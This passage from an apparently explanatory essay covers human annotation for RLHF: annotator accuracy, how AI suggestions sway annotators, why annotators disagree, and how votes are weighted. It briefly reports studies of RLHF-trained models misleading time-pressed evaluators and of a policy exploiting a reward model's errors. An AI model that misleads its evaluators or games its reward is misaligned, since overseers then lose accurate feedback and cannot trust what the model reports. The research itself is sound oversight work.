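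Chandna and colleagues then corrected the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model (Llama 3.1), and had it give its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so the model was learning to answer the questions. They found no support for the original claim.

The correction is convincing for that experiment, but it covers only one of the three experiments and included no human annotators. Chandna and colleagues also ran the newer model with the text still missing. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result. The original team told them that limited information was part of the design, since real annotators can't read everything. That might justify a poorly informed reward model, but it is a weak reason to withhold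 most of the passage from the language model, and the original paper didn't mention doing so.

The critique does not affect the figures from before RLHF. Annotators who had three minutes to choose between two answers were wrong 41–43% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those who had ten minutes to judge programs were wrong 31% of the time. The annotators had relevant skills and earned more for correct judgements. The figures from after training are still valid measurements of how people judged those particular outputs, but they no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs.

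Annotators would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish the passage within the three-minute limit, even if they skipped the argument. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The 41–43% is therefore, in effect, how often hurried annotators who had read a model's argument disagreed with people who had time to read the passage.

Wen and colleagues also report correlations that suggest the programming annotators shared many of their errors. An annotator's verdict on a program correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If annotators' errors had been independent, two annotators' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They correlated at 0.63, probably because annotators tended to try the same simple tests. Some of these programs may have come from the model trained to pass simple tests, which would have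 made shared errors more common than usual.

### More evidence or a suggested answer

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results can't show how much giving annotators more time would help. Jain and colleagues tested whether better access to sources helps. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Alone, it was right 87.7% of the time, well above the annotators' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the annotators 71.3%. Using human judgements for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

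Jain and colleagues then tested ten kinds of help for annotators on the difficult sentences. Showing only the search results and quotations worked best and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Since only the human judgements had changed, annotators must have been right on about 85% of the difficult sentences, up from 71%. When annotators also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Even the benefit of showing evidence disappeared as annotators gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate.

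Suggested answers are particularly risky because they can make annotators' errors more alike. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked annotators to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, with or without suggestions from a language model. Five people labelled each quotation. A majority chose only 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels without seeing them, compared with 81–87% when the suggestions were shown. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

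Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were more confident but no faster. The task was subjective, so Schroeder and colleagues can't show that the new labels were worse. But they do show that using these labels as ground truth for GPT-4 would be misleading. Its average score for matching the majority's labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model hadn't changed. Annotators also agreed with each other more, which an ordinary quality check would have counted as better reliability.

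Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the same risk on tasks with reference answers, such as spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual errors. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 annotators and took the most common answer from groups of three. They tested two kinds of AI help. In one, annotators saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

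Annotators' overall accuracy hardly changed with AI suggestions, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help, and on those Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The pattern is still worrying, because a developer who wants people to catch an AI's mistakes needs them to be most accurate where the AI is wrong.

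Written critiques have a similar limitation. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which CriticGPT, a model that critiques AI outputs, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage from simple forms of AI help when annotators knew that the AI was usually right, although in one of their two studies, showing annotators arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions the AI had got wrong. They also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that these were probably due in part to people knowing things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

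A developer can have annotators record a judgement before they see the AI's, which earlier studies found can reduce over-reliance. This also preserves a set of independent labels. If five annotators change their minds in the same direction after reading the same critique, the developer can check whether the critique was right instead of counting their agreement as five separate confirmations.

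## What disagreement between annotators contains

Annotators who all choose the same response may share an error, and when annotators disagree, somebody is wrong only if the question has a right answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. Response A says six minutes. Response B says ten minutes, explains how to peel the egg and warns that runny yolks can carry salmonella. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.41 in A's favour, regardless of why the other 40 chose B.

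Some of the 40 may have made a mistake, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. If so, a single score is a sensible target, and the split understates A's advantage. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) treats all disagreement as error, reasoning that if annotators agree only 60–75% of the time, at least a quarter of the data is noise. That overstates the noise even if every disagreement is a mistake. Two annotators who are each right about 85% of the time, and who make errors independently, agree on about 75% of pairs, yet only about 15% of their labels are wrong.

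Annotators may also disagree because the task is unclear. The user didn't say whether the yolk should be soft or hard, so annotators had to guess, and they might all agree if they knew. Averaging their scores combines answers to two different questions, so the developer would do better to clarify the prompt or the instructions, or to train the chatbot to ask which yolk the user wants.

Some annotators may simply like longer answers than others do. This is a difference in taste, so neither group is wrong, and someone who likes detail can accept that other people don't. A single score will suit the larger group and mildly disappoint the rest.

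Annotators can also have different standards for a good answer. Some may think a chatbot should always mention food poisoning, and would call A a bad answer even for users who like it. Others may find unrequested warnings patronising. A gap of 0.41 represents a mild preference for leaving the warning out, which neither group holds. Somebody has to choose a standard, and pooling the labels results in one that nobody has deliberately chosen.

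### What annotators split over

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, the dataset that Jha used, and in HelpSteer2, another public dataset. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's scores for two responses was taken as that annotator's preference. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa with larger differences weighted more heavily, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

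Carelessness alone could produce a disagreement rate close to 39%. If every pair had a clear winner and each annotator independently picked the wrong response 10% of the time, the four annotators judging each MultiPref pair would disagree on 34% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

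| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
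| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements about length, format, complexity and aesthetics mostly look like differences in taste. Disagreements about refusals often involve standards, as when one response lists ways to physically discipline a pet and the other says that no such method is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors.

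The table shows that most of the splits have a reasonable explanation available, but not that carelessness is rare. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators, and agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other). When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53. Length is a plausible reason for the split, but an annotator could still have chosen the long response by accident. The list has no category for accidents, and its "errors" are errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently.

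How a developer asks the question also affects which items annotators disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset twice, once by scoring each response separately and once by comparing the two. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Agreement was about the same in both formats (weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43), but the items with the most disagreement were largely different, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean identical sets.

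Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every way of asking about them. But no annotator did the same task twice, so part of the mismatch between tasks could come from individual annotators changing their minds between sessions.

### Three psychiatrists

Differences in standards are easier to recognise when annotators explain their choices. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first discussed the scales and practised on examples in a 90-minute calibration session. They then worked independently, scoring every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

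The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and a common rule of thumb treats anything under 0.40 as poor. Jafari and colleagues report the greatest divergence on responses about suicide and self-harm, where scores typically differed from the panel's average by 0.60 and 0.57 points, though their table shows very slightly more for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. ADHD was the least contested subject, at 0.46. The psychiatrists disagreed more on dangerous subjects, but the gap between suicide and ADHD was only about a seventh of a point.

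In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. The first cared most about whether a response could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold response might drive a person away from help. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't observe.

These philosophies help explain the lowest ICC, 0.087, which was for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. The psychiatrist who stressed culture gave a high score only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The safety-minded psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the other gave 163 of those a 2.

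Jafari and colleagues argue that better calibration could not resolve such disagreements, because adjudication would require an expert to give up a defensible philosophy and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. This is plausible for some of the qualities, but three people are too few to establish it. The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so differences in their scores could reflect either the philosophy or that person's scoring habits. Nobody scored a response twice, so it is also unclear how much each psychiatrist's own inconsistency contributed.

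The dispute about limits looks easier to settle than Jafari and colleagues suggest. A developer could replace the single scale with two questions, asking whether the response says that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about which of these a chatbot ought to do, but the developer could decide that openly and apply the decision to reliable labels. Clearer instructions also raised agreement among the annotators for Multimodal RewardBench, and Jafari and colleagues concede in their study's limitations that more calibration might help.

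The rubric was also new, and the paper describes it inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results, a high harm score means more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest about limits gave the highest harm scores, which fits a consistently strict judge only if high scores meant more harm.

These scores also do not translate directly into preference labels. If one psychiatrist gives both responses a 2 for stating limits and another gives both a 4, they disagree by two points but both regard the pair as a tie. Their disagreement matters a great deal for deciding whether a response is safe enough to release, but less for a reward model that learns only from comparisons.

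A much larger medical dataset gives less support to the idea that each doctor applies a personal standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response met a given criterion. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random.

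The 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are stricter than others in general. A physician who is strict about suicide and relaxed about sprained ankles would add to the 81.8% instead, so physicians' philosophies could still matter in some cases. The analysis does suggest that clearer prompts would reduce disagreement. When a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as for prompts with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

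### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators can also appear to disagree because the annotation form requires them to choose one answer. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Two annotators who accept both answers may still pick different ones.

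In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people from a group of twenty Malaysians judged three chatbot responses to each of 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, work and language. They could accept as many responses as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. A system that kept only the most accepted response to each of these prompts would discard at least one other that a majority had accepted. In one example, all three people accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted a response about language and national identity.

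Three people judged each prompt's responses, so a response needed only two votes for a majority. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each vote had been independent and had a 65% chance of acceptance, a response would have won a majority about 72% of the time, and about 81% of prompts would have had at least two such responses. The observed share was 79%, roughly what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that participants agreed about the particular responses that picking a single winner would discard. When Chua and colleagues required all three votes, the share of prompts with at least two accepted responses fell to 21.5%, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

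The high rate of acceptance still shows that these participants rarely thought only one response would do. The instructions said that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged this view.

A reward model can give high scores to two good responses rather than keeping only the winner. But a forced comparison doesn't record whether the annotator considered the other response bad or merely second best. The study didn't train a reward model, so it can't show how much this missing information affects a chatbot.

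### What pooling does to a split vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not given to the reward model. It includes who the annotator was, how she understood the instructions, and whether she was asked to judge helpfulness or harm. In their example, a company collects preferences from users of a college admissions chatbot. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information lower, although it is very important to the students who need it.

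Votes record which option annotators prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A and would gain 1 unit of benefit from getting it instead of B. The other 40% strongly prefer B and would gain 5 units from getting it instead of A. A wins the vote, but choosing A produces an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per person, while choosing B produces 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is 1.4 more.

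If the strengths were reversed, so that A's supporters gained 5 and B's supporters gained 1, A would be better by 2.6, but the votes would be the same. A reward model that learns only from those votes can't distinguish the two situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited labels. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response would help if they used words such as "much better" in roughly the same way.

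With more than two responses, pooled comparisons don't simply follow the majority either. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin. B beats C with every vote. Now average each response's share of the vote over its two comparisons:

- A: (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60%
- B: (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%
- C: (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20%

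The Borda count, a method from voting theory, ranks candidates by their total wins, where a candidate wins each time a voter prefers it to another candidate. It can rank B first even when a majority prefers A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, provided that it has unlimited labels, that annotators compare all pairs equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. This is because, when the model minimizes log-loss, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

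The ranking can therefore depend on which other responses the annotators saw. Without C, the reward model would have ranked A first. This kind of ranking also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The Borda order matches the order by average benefit under some conditions, such as when people's individual departures from the average follow the same bell curve for every response. The two orders can differ when one response divides people much more than another, as information about the Pell Grant does. Average benefit isn't always the better guide, because it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

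### Rewards with a mean and a spread

A reward gap doesn't show whether annotators are all unsure or firmly divided. Standard models often predict a clear winner even for pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's scores after combining the annotators' judgements of each pair into a single label. It predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Training Bradley-Terry models on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made them less confident overall, but didn't help them identify the divisive pairs.

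The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5. For the Bradley-Terry models, they treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement, and the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a version that outputs a mean and a variance, and Zhang and colleagues changed its training method. In their version, an annotator's preference depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards, and this difference follows a bell curve across annotators. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted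 share of each answer matches the annotators' answers as closely as possible. Training also accounts for annotators judging similar responses alike.

Suppose two pairs of responses both have an average difference of 0. In the first pair, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. In the second pair, the standard deviation is 3, and the model predicts that 13% will call a tie, 31% will strongly prefer one response, and another 31% will strongly prefer the other. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a gap of 0.

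This model scored an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, against 0.458 for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, against 0.489. Both gains are about 0.16, and accuracy at predicting annotators' choices hardly changed. But the baselines were slightly worse than chance, so the two models beat chance by only 0.12 to 0.15. At 0.615, the first model still gets the order wrong almost four times in ten.

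Even a weak detector can help people choose what to review. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test in which a language model judges chatbots' answers, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, one response complied with a request and the other refused. WildBench's judge preferred the compliant response in all 21, so a chatbot with a stricter policy would lose marks for a choice that annotators might well disagree about.

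A developer can also use the spread of judgements in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range did so on 13%, with almost no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This works because the two sets of labels conflict on answers that are helpful but harmful. The same rule would also lower the score of an unusual poem that some annotators love and others dislike.

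The predicted spread is hard to interpret on its own. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale. They add two yes-or-no labels for each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one.

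Suppose a response's scores are normally distributed and the two thresholds are at 0 and 1. If 98% of judgements put the response above the low threshold and 2% put it above the high one, the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is almost 2.

Adding these labels raised the accuracy of a model trained on MultiPref from 73% to between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. But the extra labels in these experiments came from another reward model or from AI judges, so the improvement may come from those systems' ability to judge quality. The labels contain no information about how people differ.

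### Keeping disagreement or filtering it out

Filtering makes most sense when labels are plainly wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the series that Rufus-Air's reward model comes from, checked existing labels against two reward models and flipped those that both contradicted. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the flipped labels. When a single older reward model was the filter, they agreed with only 57%, so that filter would have spoiled about three labels for every four it corrected.

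Removing every pair that divides annotators is a cruder method. It always improves agreement statistics because it removes the disagreements. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, dropping the most divisive comparisons raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, but that doesn't show that the remaining labels were more valid. Removing divisive pairs also tends to discard close comparisons between good responses, which may be the most useful examples for training a reward model.

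Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with the summaries from OpenAI's early project. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had high agreement, one had low agreement, one had mixed agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on mixed agreement levels was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was the least accurate. The table shows how well each model's scores correlated with experts' scores for a separate set of news summaries.

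| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High-agreement comparisons seem to teach factual consistency well and relevance less well, but much of the variation in the table may be due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor say that the random and spread sets had similar mixes of agreement levels, yet the models trained on them scored 0.69 and 0.35 on factual consistency. The poor results for low agreement are more consistent, which makes sense because majority labels on evenly split pairs are close to arbitrary.

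A later test in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots designed to be engaging, also suggests that training can tolerate disagreement. Reward models trained on one label per pair, including pairs on which annotators disagreed, still predicted unanimous choices well. Unanimous labels mattered more for evaluation, because the trained models looked hardly better than untrained ones when tested on single labels. The developers add that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

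Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the most striking figures in favour of keeping disagreement in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, and used the ratings to train seven language models to be less toxic. Training on every individual rating reduced a toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the responses on which everyone agreed.

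These training sets differed in size as well as in how they handled disagreement. There were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 responses, and people agreed completely on about 15% of the responses. Averaging the ratings for each response, which also leaves one label per response, worked almost as well as keeping them all, reducing toxicity by 0.229. The main benefit may therefore come from recording that opinion only leaned one way, which a majority vote hides, rather than from preserving each person's view. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented minority views better.

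Fang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with ones trained on vote shares, using the same pairs. With MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (76% against 72%) but lower accuracy on a second benchmark (57% against 59%). The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. The language model trained against the majority-label reward model soon began to exploit its errors, while the one trained against the vote-share reward model held up better. Another reward model scored the results, so this is only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

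If a developer keeps disagreement in the labels, the chatbot still has to answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways to do so. When asked about Malaysian independence, a chatbot could give both dates and explain them, answer from the perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as people in the population would. Giving both dates seems best here, because both mark real events. Matching the population would be a poor choice for a question such as which planet is hottest, since the chatbot would tell some users that it is Mercury.

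## Equal weighting and its alternatives

When a question has a right answer, such as which planet is hottest, some annotators' labels deserve more trust than others, but ordinary reward-model training counts every label equally. Voting theorists have worked out when equal votes serve a group well, and their results also show how much a developer can lose by ignoring who gave each label.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

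In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analysed a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, like a jury deciding between guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his result as the first and simplest of its kind. It assumes that one option is right and that each member picks it with the same probability p, above one half. It also assumes that members vote independently, so once we know which option is right, one member's vote tells us nothing more about another's. A majority of an odd-sized group of three or more is then likelier to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

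Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out that if everyone acts on the same piece of information, the majority is right with probability p however many people vote. In their review *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Annotation projects plausibly face it too, since guidance that makes annotators better at the task can also lead them all to the same mistake.

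The assumption of equal competence is easier to relax. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), if members' average competence is above one half, the probability that the majority is right still approaches one as the group grows, under mild conditions. In a small group, however, adding much weaker voters can lower the majority's accuracy before further growth raises it again.

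### One expert and four others

Suppose five annotators judge the same pairs of medical answers and make their errors independently. One is an expert who picks the better answer 90% of the time, and the other four each do so 60% of the time.

A majority needs three correct votes. When the expert is right, at least two of the others must be right as well, which happens 82.1% of the time. When the expert is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which happens 47.5% of the time. The majority's accuracy is therefore

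0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786

The majority vote is right 78.6% of the time, which is better than the average annotator (66%) but worse than the expert alone. A developer who paid for the four extra opinions would therefore get less accurate labels by taking a majority vote. Matching the expert's accuracy with equal votes would take about 40 annotators who are each right 60% of the time.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to combine such votes in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. An annotator with competence p votes for A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1 − p if B is better. Her vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product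 into a sum, so each vote should have the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The expert's weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. Each of the others has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for a total of about 1.62. The expert's vote therefore decides the result even when the other four all disagree with her, and the group's accuracy is 90%. But if she votes for A and they all vote for B, the chance that A is better is only 64%.

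Six annotators of this kind could outvote the expert if they were unanimous, but adding them would raise accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.1%. Three such experts deciding by majority would be right 97.2% of the time. Shapley and Grofman derive the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, also assuming that votes are independent and that both options are equally likely to be right before any votes are seen.

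Now suppose a popular medical myth misleads the four non-experts, so they are right only 40% of the time. The equal-vote majority's accuracy falls to 49.0%. The better answer's expected share of the vote is (0.9 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.5. The best-fitting reward gap is therefore ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same reward, even though the expert picks the better one 90% of the time.

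In this case, the optimal weighting formula gives each misled annotator a weight of −0.41, so their vote for B counts as weak evidence for A. The group's decision still follows the expert and is right 90% of the time.

### When competence has to be estimated

A developer could estimate these weights by testing annotators on gold questions, but small tests give poor estimates. On 20 gold questions, an annotator who is right 60% of the time will usually get between 8 and 16 right. Those scores give weights from −0.41 to 1.39, so the developer might reverse her votes or treat her as a near-expert. The expert has about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, which would give her an infinite weight.

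*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that no rule based on such test scores is best for every possible set of true competences. For very short tests, it analyses a more cautious weight, the estimated competence minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it can't take full advantage of one very good annotator. In the example, even with perfect estimates, the expert would get a weight of 0.4 and the other four would get 0.1 each, so the vote would be tied if all four disagreed with her.

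In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate annotators' competence without gold labels. It assumes that each pair has a true label that nobody observes, and that annotators make errors independently of one another given that label.

The method describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label for each possible true label. In the expert's matrix, she would say A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better. An annotator who tends to choose whichever response comes first would be accurate when the first response is better and inaccurate when the second is, a difference that would not show in a single competence score.

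The procedure usually starts by treating the share of votes for A as the probability that A is better. If the expert alone votes for A, that probability is 20%, so her vote counts as one fifth of a correct answer and four fifths of a wrong one. The procedure adds up these fractions over all the pairs she judged to get a first estimate of her confusion matrix, and does the same for every other annotator.

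It then uses the matrices to infer each pair's label again:

P(A is better) ∝ (share of pairs where A is better) × (each annotator's probability of voting as she did if A is better)

The last term is a product over all the annotators who judged the pair. The procedure calculates the same quantity for B and scales the two to add up to 1. It updates the matrices from the new probabilities, infers the labels again, and repeats until the numbers stop changing much. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

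The table follows the original example, with the other four annotators right 60% of the time. It assumes that the supply of pairs is unlimited and that each annotator is equally accurate whether A or B is better.

| Stage | Expert's estimated competence | Others' estimated competence | Estimated chance that the expert is right when all four disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | – | – | 20% |
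| After round 1 | 66% | 63% | 20% |
| After round 2 | 70% | 63% | 22% |
| After round 10 | 80% | 62% | 37% |
| When the numbers settle | 90% | 60% | 64% |

The procedure finds the expert without an answer key because she agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while any two of the others agree on 52%. This difference makes sense if she is usually right and they are often wrong in unrelated ways. But distinguishing 58% agreement from 52% takes hundreds of shared pairs, and many annotators never judge that many with the same colleagues.

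When the assumptions hold, the gain can be substantial. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovers 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When annotators' error rates depend on the true label, they recover 79.4% and 88.1%. A simpler reliability-weighted vote does no better than majority voting in either case. With three votes, weighting changes the result only if one annotator outweighs the other two together.

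### Reliability estimates in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies Dawid-Skene to preference labels. Its method, RGPO, has three possible labels (A, B and tie), so an annotator who avoids choosing between A and B will have high values in the tie column of her confusion matrix. RGPO drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie. It trains on the rest with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a similar method, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

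Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with two small open language models and three training methods. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores. The largest gains came with a training method called SimPO. On HelpSteer2, one model's raw win rate was 31.6% before any preference training, 12.3% after SimPO alone, and 25.6% after SimPO with RGPO.

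Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use a related method that doesn't need several labels for each pair. It compares each label with the language model's own current prediction. Let m be the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice being the better response, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = mη / (mη + (1 − m)(1 − η))

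Suppose a 90% reliable annotator prefers a response that the model gives only a 5% chance of being better. Then w, the probability that her label is correct, is about 0.32, so training pushes the model mostly towards the response she rejected. Her new reliability is the average of w over all her labels.

Both teams trained models on MultiPref, where annotators have identity numbers. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates after an adjustment for answer length.

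| Method and language model | DPO alone | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| RGPO, Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RE-PO, Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RE-PO, Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |

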